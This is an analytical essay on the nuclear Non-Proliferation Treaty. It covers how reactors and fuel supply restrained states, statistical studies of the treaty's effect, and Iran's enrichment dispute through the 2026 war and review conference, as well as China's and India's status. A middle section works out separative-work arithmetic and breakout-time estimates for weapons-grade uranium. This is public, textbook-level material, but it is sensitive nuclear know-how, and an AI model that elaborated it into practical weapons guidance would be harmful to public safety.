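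Miller thinks a nuclear power programme restrains a state in two ways, one of which is by attracting attention. Reactors are large and usually inspected, and foreign firms help to build them. To test whether this exposes secret weapons work, Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time when the country had a power reactor operating or under construction, and 52 percent of the time when it did not. But they overestimated it 48 percent of the time in countries with reactors, compared with 15 percent in the others. So reactors made analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate. Suspicion may have been enough to restrain states, because the United States imposed sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which a country with reactors was pursuing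 weapons, compared with 9 percent for countries without them.

A government that wanted a bomb could avoid this attention by not building power reactors. Israel and North Korea both built their plutonium reactors in secret. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. But Iraq was turning to enrichment, and by the Gulf War of 1990–91 it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Such cases also complicate Miller's statistics, because if determined states avoid power reactors, the states that build them will look restrained whether or not the reactors have any effect.

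The second restraint is dependence on foreign fuel. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which run on enriched uranium and need fresh fuel every year or two. In 2017 only 12 countries made fuel rods for them, while 31 had working nuclear power programmes. A state that imports its fuel may lose much of its electricity if its supplier stops deliveries.

Sweden shows how a state could become dependent on a nuclear supplier by accident. In the late 1940s it planned a power programme that would also produce plutonium for weapons. But its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and making weapons with them would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had worked out that light-water reactors would be cheaper. These needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspections, and the United States kept the uranium's price low to encourage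 countries to choose light-water reactors. Sweden's dependence on these supplies gave the United States a means of preventing it from building a bomb.

Taiwan and South Korea had started weapons programmes before they began building power reactors in the 1970s. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada told South Korea it would get no reactors unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. But the United States was also threatening to withdraw its military protection and cut off aid, so these cases cannot show what the threat to fuel supplies would have achieved alone. Miller describes them, with Sweden and Japan, as easy cases, since all four countries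 were allies or friends of the United States.

Dependence on foreign suppliers failed to stop four other countries with power programmes from pursuing nuclear weapons. France chose reactors that could make plutonium without foreign supplies, and the United States did not threaten it with sanctions. The United States did impose sanctions on India and Pakistan, but waived them when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders believed that the sanctions against them were partly about apartheid and would continue even if they gave up the bomb. This leverage therefore works only if the supplier will cut off supplies and the recipient believes that complying will restore them.

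In all these cases, access mattered because the supplier could withdraw it. A chip needs no refuelling, so a supplier of AI chips would have to rely mainly on threatening to withhold replacements and newer chips.

### Why the treaty's own effect is hard to measure

A separate group of studies compares members of the NPT with non-members. Members pursue nuclear weapons less often, but states choose whether to join, and those that don't want the weapons are the most likely to join. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates this selection problem with three imaginary members. The first never wanted a bomb, so it joins gladly and collects the benefits. The second wanted one but joins under pressure from its allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions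 then stand in its way. In the third, one government joins in good faith and a later one regrets it but doesn't dare expel the inspectors, because that would reveal its plans.

The treaty restrains the second and third countries but makes no difference to the first, which doesn't want a bomb. All three appear in the data as members without weapons. Asking them wouldn't help to tell them apart, because any country that wanted a bomb would claim that it didn't.

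Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) reviewed thirteen earlier statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. To try to reduce the selection problem, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, based on its observable characteristics. They then paired each member in a given year with a non-member that had looked about equally likely to join. In the matched sample, the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, a reduction of more than four fifths.

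CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, and that seems fair. Its weakness is that matching works only on what researchers can observe, and governments try to conceal any wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result, though smaller ones could still have inflated its size. CSIS doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, since nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random.

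Defenders of the treaty also have a simpler piece of evidence. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea is a near exception. It joined in 1985, and in 1992, while it was still a member, IAEA analysis indicated that it had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

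Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is right, it covers the effect of membership as a whole, which includes inspections, the risk of punishment, the reassurance that neighbours have joined, and access to technology. It cannot separate their effects.

### Alliances, threats and superpower collusion

In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave President Kennedy a list of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk names them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight built the bomb, and three of the other four (Australia, Japan and West Germany) were under American protection.

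This fits the view that security guarantees were the main cause of restraint. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States repeated its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that gave up the nuclear option, while the Soviet Union suppressed any nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. But Japan and West Germany also ran reactors on American uranium and joined the NPT in the 1970s, so the guarantees, the fuel and the treaty could each explain their restraint equally well. Sweden is more informative because it depended on American fuel without belonging to an American alliance, though historians also cite other reasons for its decision not to build nuclear weapons.

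Threats are even harder to assess. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud thinks sanctions have a mixed record against such determined states but have deterred others. If so, most of their successes can't be counted, because a government deterred by sanctions never starts a programme. Robichaud perhaps gives the most weight to a fourth cause, the norm that developed against acquiring nuclear weapons, which is no easier to measure.

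Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine several of these causes in one theory. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superpower loses influence when a country in its own camp gets the bomb. The United States learned this from France, which became a more difficult member of NATO, and the Soviet Union from China.
2. Stopping such countries takes threats and bribes, which are expensive. If one superpower pays that price alone, the other can exploit the situation.
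3. Both therefore do better by colluding, like two firms in a cartel. They share the cost of enforcement, and neither takes advantage while the other is enforcing.
4. Even together they cannot afford to coerce everyone. Most states have to comply willingly, so the terms must be good enough for them to accept. This is where the "grand bargain" comes in.
5. A state is more willing to accept if it expects the superpowers to stop its rivals from getting the bomb. Coercing a few states thus helps to persuade the rest, and the compliance of the rest keeps the coercion affordable.

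Coe and Vaynman support this with the history of the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They infer that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. The fifth step resembles Frank Aiken's original case for the treaty, that a state gains when its neighbours give up the bomb too. In Coe and Vaynman's account, however, two powerful states also enforce the neighbours' promises.

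In Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of scholarly reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman give too much weight to France and China. He gives more to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the rough equality in nuclear forces that pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. He also argues that both superpowers put wider strategy ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted. As an example, another reviewer, the historian Hal Brands, cites Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". A cartel that makes exceptions for useful friends can still restrain most states, but the theory then needs to explain which friends are exempted.

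If Coe and Vaynman are right, the system is only as strong as co-operation among the largest powers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that competition among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding that co-operation.

### What access contributed

No study isolates the effect of access, but there is reason to doubt that it was the main thing holding states to the treaty, since for many years a state could get a reactor without joining. Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa all built power reactors with foreign help while they were outside the NPT. The United States did not require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities until 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of exporting countries, did not until 1992. Until then, non-members could buy reactors on easier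 terms than members, who had accepted the treaty's restraints.

Fuhrmann finds that civil nuclear aid makes weapons programmes more likely, while Fuhrmann and Lupu find that the treaty makes them much less likely. If both findings are right, the treaty must have worked through parts other than civil aid, and those parts must have outweighed the effect of the technical help that came with membership.

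Access probably mattered more for getting signatures. West Germany and Italy worried in 1967 about losing civil nuclear power, and a treaty that threatened their industries might well have failed. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, access meant that states not set on a bomb gave up little by forgoing one, which left fewer states to coerce. It also gave suppliers leverage over a few states that were more tempted to build one, such as Taiwan and South Korea.

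Civil nuclear aid also spread some of the means to make weapons. South Africa, India and Pakistan all used their power programmes to justify building the plants that later made their bomb material. Suppliers learned to treat reactors separately from fuel-making technology. In the 1970s the United States blocked all or part of proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got stricter safeguards attached.

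Suppliers still try to obtain restraint directly, by offering civil nuclear co-operation to states that promise not to make nuclear fuel. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017) argues that such offers are likely to work only at the earliest stage, before a country has built anything that would be hard to give up. By this argument, they could plausibly have worked with Saudi Arabia and Jordan, but Japan and South Korea were already too far along. The United States had by then persuaded the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan to make this promise, but it was having trouble with Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. One reason, according to Volpe, was that France and Russia were eager to sell reactors and fuel services on looser terms, and China would eventually do the same.

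## Iran's enrichment programme and the line between fuel and weapons

Iran has tested the suppliers' efforts to limit fuel-making more than any other country has. It joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, built enrichment plants, and says their purpose is peaceful. Other governments have doubted this for more than twenty years. Since June 2025 the United States and Israel have twice gone to war with Iran, each time giving its nuclear programme as a reason.

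### How much work enrichment takes

Modern plants enrich uranium in centrifuges. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it very fast. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 drift outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas so little that operators link many of them into a cascade. To go from reactor fuel to bomb material, they feed the enriched gas back through. They may have to rearrange some pipes, but they can use the same kind of centrifuge.

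Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The calculation starts from a value function, in which x is the fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two kinds of uranium and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either direction. If F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, the work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

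Work = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + T·V(x<sub>T</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>)

All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in the product or the tails, so F = P(x<sub>P</sub> − x<sub>T</sub>) / (x<sub>F</sub> − x<sub>T</sub>), and T = F − P.

Suppose a plant takes natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) to 4.5 percent, a typical level for a power reactor, and leaves tails of 0.3 percent. Each kilogram of product needs 10.22 kilograms of feed and leaves 9.22 kilograms of tails:

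2.780 + 9.22 × 5.771 − 10.22 × 4.869 ≈ 6.23 units

Now suppose the operators take the 4.5 percent uranium to 90 percent and leave tails of 0.711 percent, which they can use again as natural uranium. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium needs 23.57 kilograms of the 4.5 percent material:

1.758 + 22.57 × 4.869 − 23.57 × 2.780 ≈ 46 units

Making those 23.57 kilograms had already taken 23.57 × 6.23, or about 147 units. The total is about 193 units per kilogram, and the plant has done three quarters of that work by the time the uranium is fit for an ordinary power station.

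Enrichment removes unwanted atoms from uranium. Most of the atoms that must be removed to reach 90 percent uranium-235 are already gone at 4.5 percent, even though 4.5 is much closer to the natural level of 0.7 percent than to 90. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant lost none of those 7, it would have to remove about 840 other atoms to reach 4.5 percent, and then only about 150 more to reach 90 percent.

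The scale of the civilian industry makes the problem worse. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching the uranium for it takes about 125,000 units of separative work. An enrichment plant big enough to supply one such reactor could instead make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 25 bombs a year.

### Breakout time

For enrichment, breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) puts that amount at 25 kilograms enriched to 90 percent. A rough estimate of breakout time is the remaining separative work divided by the plant's annual capacity. The table gives this estimate for a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units a year. It assumes that the tails fall back to the enrichment level in the row above,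 so enriching from 60 percent, for example, leaves tails of 20 percent.

| Starting material | Amount needed for one bomb | Work remaining | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,020 kg | 4,820 units | 50 weeks |
| 4.5 percent | 590 kg | 1,150 units | 12 weeks |
| 20 percent | 138 kg | 243 units | 18 days |
| 60 percent | 44 kg | 56 units | 4 days |

These times are optimistic for the state, since they leave out rearranging the cascades and filling them with gas. They also leave out everything that comes after enrichment, such as turning the gas into metal and building a warhead. And breakout time measures what a state could do, whatever it intends. (For a chip cluster, the equivalent would be the time needed to switch it to a forbidden training run.)

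A plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year could make only about 4 percent of the fuel for one large reactor. So a plant can be far too small to matter for a country's power supply but large enough to produce a bomb's worth of uranium every year. Iran's plants were in this range for much of their history, and the country's one working power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel.

### Undeclared sites and the finding of 2005

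In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The next year the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out nuclear activities without declaring them. Iran also admitted to undeclared experiments in separating plutonium at the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied in 1967. On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and the UN Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006.

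The NPT does not forbid enrichment under safeguards, so Iran's breach was keeping its enrichment secret. The United States went further than the IAEA's board. Goodman reports that it concluded the undeclared programme was meant to produce weapons, which would violate Article II.

There was evidence for that conclusion. According to Davenport, who covers non-proliferation at the Arms Control Association, Iran ran an organised effort to develop nuclear weapons until 2003. The IAEA later judged that some relevant work had continued until 2009, but found no credible evidence of any after that.

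In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. The discovery cast doubt on every estimate of breakout time based on declared centrifuges, because such estimates are useful only if there are no undeclared centrifuges.

### The 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran got relief from sanctions. The parties did not settle whether Iran had a right to enrich, and they could not rely on any physical difference between a peaceful centrifuge and a military one. They agreed on quantities instead:

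| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of hexafluoride, or about 200 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge manufacture | Continuous | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | Continuous | 25 years |

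Each of the 5,060 old centrifuges could do slightly under one unit of separative work a year. Together they could do about 4,800 units a year, which is the work needed to get from natural uranium to one bomb. The permitted stock of enriched uranium would have saved Iran nearly a fifth of that work. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

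The limits depended on each other. Without a cap on the stock, Iran could have stayed at 3.67 percent enrichment and accumulated the roughly 750 kilograms of uranium needed as feed for a bomb. It could also have kept its stock small but, without a cap on centrifuges, built a plant large enough to turn natural uranium into material for a bomb within weeks. Inspectors tracked uranium from the mine and centrifuges from the workshop because a secret plant would have needed both.

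The expiry dates were the deal's weak point. The limit on centrifuges would have lapsed in about 2026, and Iran could then have shortened its breakout time without breaking the agreement. Supporters replied that ten years of warning was better than none, and that the NPT's ban on weapons would remain.

The deal did not last long enough for the dates to matter. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although Iran was complying, and reimposed sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent and reduced the inspectors' access.

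By 13 June 2025, according to IAEA figures quoted by Davenport, Iran had 6,024.4 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5 percent, 184.1 kilograms up to 20 percent and 440.9 kilograms up to 60 percent. By the arithmetic above, the 60 percent material alone was enough for ten bombs. Iran had no reactor that used 60 percent fuel. It had made the material with better centrifuges than the deal allowed, but the enrichment process was the same.

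### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States later joined the bombing.

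*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The campaign also ended the accounting that any estimate of breakout time depends on. Iran still admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, including the Tehran reactor in December 2025, but not to the sites that were attacked. It has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

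The plant at Isfahan matters because Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium needs little more enrichment for a bomb. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes about 56 units of enrichment work per bomb, which some 350 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do in two months, in a much smaller building than Natanz. Bombing therefore removed most of Iran's known capacity but left outsiders unable to say how close it was to a bomb. Nobody has shown that Iran is doing this further enrichment. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort since the strikes to rebuild its enrichment capability.

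### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Davenport had not seen Iran's proposal and reconstructed it from officials' descriptions. Iran would pause enrichment for several years, then resume it to fuel planned research reactors, enriching to up to 20 percent with up to 30 cascades of a newer centrifuge, the IR-6. It also offered not to accumulate enriched gas, to accept broad IAEA oversight and to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent. The United States wanted all enrichment ended, Iran's nuclear facilities dismantled and its enriched uranium removed.

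Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, objected that 20 percent was more than five times the limit in the 2015 deal. Davenport argues that Witkoff focused too much on this number, since breakout time also depends on the centrifuges and on how much enriched uranium a state keeps. If Iran kept none, it would have to start from natural uranium. The criticism is fair, but the rest of the offer was not very restrictive either. If each of the 30 cascades held about 170 centrifuges, and each centrifuge did about five separative work units a year, the plant could turn natural uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about ten weeks. Davenport also thinks the offer fell short, but treats it as an opening bid.

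The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, before the technical talks that negotiators had agreed to hold on 2 March. Trump said that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency saw no sign of a structured weapons programme. Breakout time covers only enrichment, not building a weapon, so even a very short one would not have justified Trump's claim. Iran's known enrichment plants were also not operating.

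A ceasefire began on 8 April, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. It gave them until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions. Fighting resumed in July, and they missed the deadline. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the memorandum an "available basis" for new talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The Strait of Hormuz was still closed, and the American naval blockade of Iran was still in place.

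### How the dispute blocked the 2026 Review Conference

The 2026 review conference met in New York from late April to 22 May, during this war. On the first day the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Iran and some other states replied that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked the inspected facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

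Early drafts of the final document covered both complaints, mentioning Iran's non-compliance and undeclared material as well as the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, kept shortening the text to try to reach agreement. The last version had only one paragraph about Iran, in brackets to show that delegates had not agreed on it. It contained the disputed sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons.

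On its face, that sentence demanded nothing of Iran beyond its existing promise in Article II, but it singled Iran out for a duty that all the non-nuclear-weapon states share. Neither side gave way. Viet never put the document forward for adoption, and said that for this reason "no one blocked consensus", according to Flatoff and Kimball. The American representative said that his delegation had been ready to accept the text and that Iran had held the other parties hostage. He then proposed adopting the part about improving the review process as a separate decision. Russia and China objected to splitting the document, according to the United Nations record, and that part failed too.

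Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the conference's failure but says the conference would probably have failed anyway. Delegates also disagreed about North Korea and the Russian-occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine, and the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations. Because the conference needs every member's agreement, it is a poor place to judge a war between two of them, and Chatham House recommends against using it for that purpose.

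### The debate about leaving the treaty

In September 2026, members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By November, several such bills were pending. One senior member questioned what the treaty was worth after the attacks and called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

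Parliament is unlikely to decide on withdrawal alone. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security committee, said that members were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently once the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026), a Russian-language report quoting the Iranian agency Fars. The bills are therefore partly a threat the leadership can use in negotiations. As of early December Iran remained a party to the treaty.

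The case for leaving the treaty is that Iran accepted its restraints, and two states with nuclear weapons still bombed facilities that were under inspection. Opponents of withdrawal answer that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and that leaving would look like a decision to build a bomb and might bring another attack. Withdrawal would end Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors, but they already see very little.

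Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites Al Arabiya for a Qatari and Pakistani plan to cap Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 deal. Five days later Iran's foreign ministry denied that it had held any recent nuclear talks or intended to reduce enrichment, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Even if both sides accepted the cap, it would not restore the 2015 deal, because inspectors would first have to find the uranium enriched to 60 percent. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief also insists no enriched uranium will leave the country.

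### Attempts to buy out enrichment

Because enrichment is hard to police, suppliers have tried to make it unnecessary for other countries. A country with one or two reactors can usually buy fuel abroad for less than it would cost to build its own enrichment plant. Its main worry is that a supplier might cut it off for political reasons. Supply assurances are promises meant to remove that worry, and fuel banks back them with reserves of uranium.

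The IAEA owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that received its first uranium in 2019. It can hold up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, enough to load one large reactor once. A state in good standing with inspectors can buy from it at the market price if its normal supply fails for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia. No state is known to have drawn on either.

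Neither bank requires its customers to give up enrichment. President Bush's 2004 offer did, and Goodman reports that some governments suspected an attempt to deprive them of fuel-making technology. Countries that mine uranium, such as Canada and South Africa, also had a commercial reason to keep the option, since enriched uranium sells for more than ore. The later banks avoided this dispute and can reassure a state that already prefers to import fuel, but they do little to persuade one that wants its own plant. Iran also could not have used the IAEA's bank while the agency's board was still considering Iran's safeguards violations.

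Witkoff made Iran a more generous offer in 2026, free fuel for its research reactors for life if it stopped enriching. By his account, the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that they had only ever wanted to enrich. Davenport finds the refusal unsurprising. Iran regards enrichment as a matter of sovereignty, and it had little reason to trust the United States, which had left the 2015 deal and joined in bombing Iran during earlier negotiations. American fuel would also have required a nuclear co-operation agreement, which Congress could block.

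Iran's distrust of foreign fuel is older than these disputes. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought a share in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from it. Iran has also had trouble buying fuel for the Tehran reactor, which may be why it kept a seven- or eight-year supply. The IAEA had publicly recorded that supply, which contained 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, far too little for a bomb, but Witkoff took it as evidence of a plot.

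Unlike Iran, the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up both enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. It made this legally binding promise, which American officials came to call the "gold standard", in its 2009 agreement with the United States. It then bought four large South Korean reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. The UAE got a good bargain, but it was also unusually easy to persuade, because it was still at the early stage at which Volpe expects such offers to work and it relied on the United States for protection.

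The Emirates asked for and got the right to seek new terms if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East better ones. In July 2026 Trump approved a nuclear co-operation agreement with Saudi Arabia. In the Arms Control Association's *Trump's Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal Compromises Essential Nonproliferation Guardrails* (2026), experts warn that the deal could give the kingdom technology needed for a bomb and encourage other countries to seek enrichment. The deal may also give the Emirates grounds to reopen the pledge they made in 2009.

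## China and India: who is recognized as a nuclear-weapon state

China and India both built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and both called the treaty discriminatory. China first tested in October 1964 and India in May 1974. The treaty recognizes only countries that tested before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so China could join as one, while India could join only by giving up its weapons. China joined in 1992. India still hasn't, but the main nuclear exporters agreed in 2008 to trade with it.

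### How the cut-off worked

Status under Article IX.3 depends on whether and when a state made and exploded a nuclear device, which outsiders can usually establish. Nuclear explosions register on seismometers, and those above ground also scatter radioactive debris. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but they learned from the test debris that it had used uranium-235. A rule based on owning weapons would have depended on spies or on what governments chose to declare.

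| State | First nuclear test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state (now Russia) |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
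| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985 without weapons, declared its withdrawal final in 2003 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| South Africa | None confirmed | Joined in 1991 without weapons, after dismantling six bombs |

The rule takes no account of how many weapons a state has or how it behaves. It left one case unsettled, the break-up of the Soviet Union. Soviet weapons remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan also had the main Soviet test site. Governments negotiated a settlement in which Russia alone took over the Soviet Union's status, and by the end of 1994 the other three had joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states.

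The cutoff date had already passed when the superpowers introduced their identical drafts in August 1967, so no government could rush a test to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. India might otherwise have been tempted to, since Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy programme, had said after China's first test that India could build a bomb in about 18 months. China had exploded five devices by the end of 1966, and nobody expected it to give up its weapons. It would almost certainly never have joined a treaty that classed it as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

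The five nuclear-weapon states are now also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but the two groups did not match in 1968, so recognition was not simply a privilege of permanent membership. The government in Taiwan held China's seat at the time, and it signed the NPT on the first day as a state without nuclear weapons. The People's Republic took over the seat in 1971, after the treaty had entered into force.

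### China's route into the treaty

China took no part in negotiating the NPT. It had denounced the 1963 treaty against above-ground nuclear tests as an attempt by three powers to preserve their monopoly. In 1968 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the NPT a fraud that the United States and the Soviet Union had devised together. China objected that other countries had to renounce nuclear weapons while the superpowers remained free to build more.

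At that time China did not accept the treaty's aim. Its foreign minister, Chen Yi, said in 1965 that he hoped African and Asian countries would make atomic bombs themselves, and that it would be better if more countries had them. China met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state from the day the treaty opened, so it was not staying out to gain recognition.

China's policy changed gradually in the 1980s. It joined the IAEA in 1984, and that year Premier Zhao Ziyang said that China did not encourage proliferation or help other countries develop nuclear weapons, though he still criticised the NPT as discriminatory. A voluntary safeguards agreement took effect in 1989, and China sent observers to the treaty's review conference in 1990. In August 1991, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Premier Li Peng announced that China had decided in principle to join the treaty. China joined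 in March 1992, and France joined that August.

When China joined the treaty, it described non-proliferation as a step towards the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, not an end in itself. It called on the states with the largest arsenals to make cuts first, and on all nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use the weapons first. China could therefore present its accession as consistent with what it had always said about disarmament. It also declared Taiwan's ratification void.

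Historians give more weight to China's circumstances in 1991. China was trying to recover its diplomatic standing after the killings around Tiananmen Square two years earlier. France had announced in June that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five outside the treaty. The American Congress was debating China's trade privileges, and the discovery of a reactor China was building in Algeria had drawn attention to its nuclear exports. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a history of China's non-proliferation policy, credits American pressure and inducements with much of the change, alongside a shift in how China saw its interests. These explanations are compatible, and historians have too little access to Chinese records from the period to rank them with much confidence.

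China also wanted foreign reactors, but joining the treaty was not enough to get American ones. China and the United States had signed a nuclear co-operation agreement in 1985, but Congress made exports conditional on assurances about China's own nuclear sales. China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the 1980s, and in the mid-1990s, after China joined the NPT, a Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for centrifuges. American nuclear exports could begin only in 1998, after China promised not to assist uninspected facilities abroad or start new nuclear projects in Iran. China accepted some restraint in exchange for access, but the restraint applied to its sales to other countries, and the two governments negotiated it outside the treaty.

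### What the status gave China

As a nuclear-weapon state, China did not have to give up any weapons, and the treaty set no limit on how many more it could build. Outside estimates put its stockpile at about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in early 2025. Like the other four nuclear-weapon states, China chooses which civilian sites to open to inspectors and can veto amendments. It also takes part in their joint work, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China's national report to the 2026 review conference follows a format the five agreed on in 2013.

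Being recognized as a nuclear-weapon state did not exempt China from the treaty's limits on nuclear exports or from its Article VI duty to negotiate on disarmament. China argues that the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's warheads, must make deep cuts first. That argument was easier to accept when China had 260 warheads and was adding few.

Many non-nuclear-weapon states also deny that the NPT gives anyone a right to keep nuclear weapons. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state only "for the purposes of this Treaty". They read the definition as identifying the states that had the weapons in 1967 and therefore have to negotiate them away.

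### India's 1974 test and the suppliers' response

India exploded its first nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its word.

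Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, and it suspended nuclear aid within days of the test. Sokolski counts the test as a violation of India's pledges to both suppliers. Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb and that the test had not been all that peaceful. But India had not violated the NPT, because it had never signed it. Its promises were in bilateral agreements that did not define "peaceful" clearly enough to rule out an explosion.

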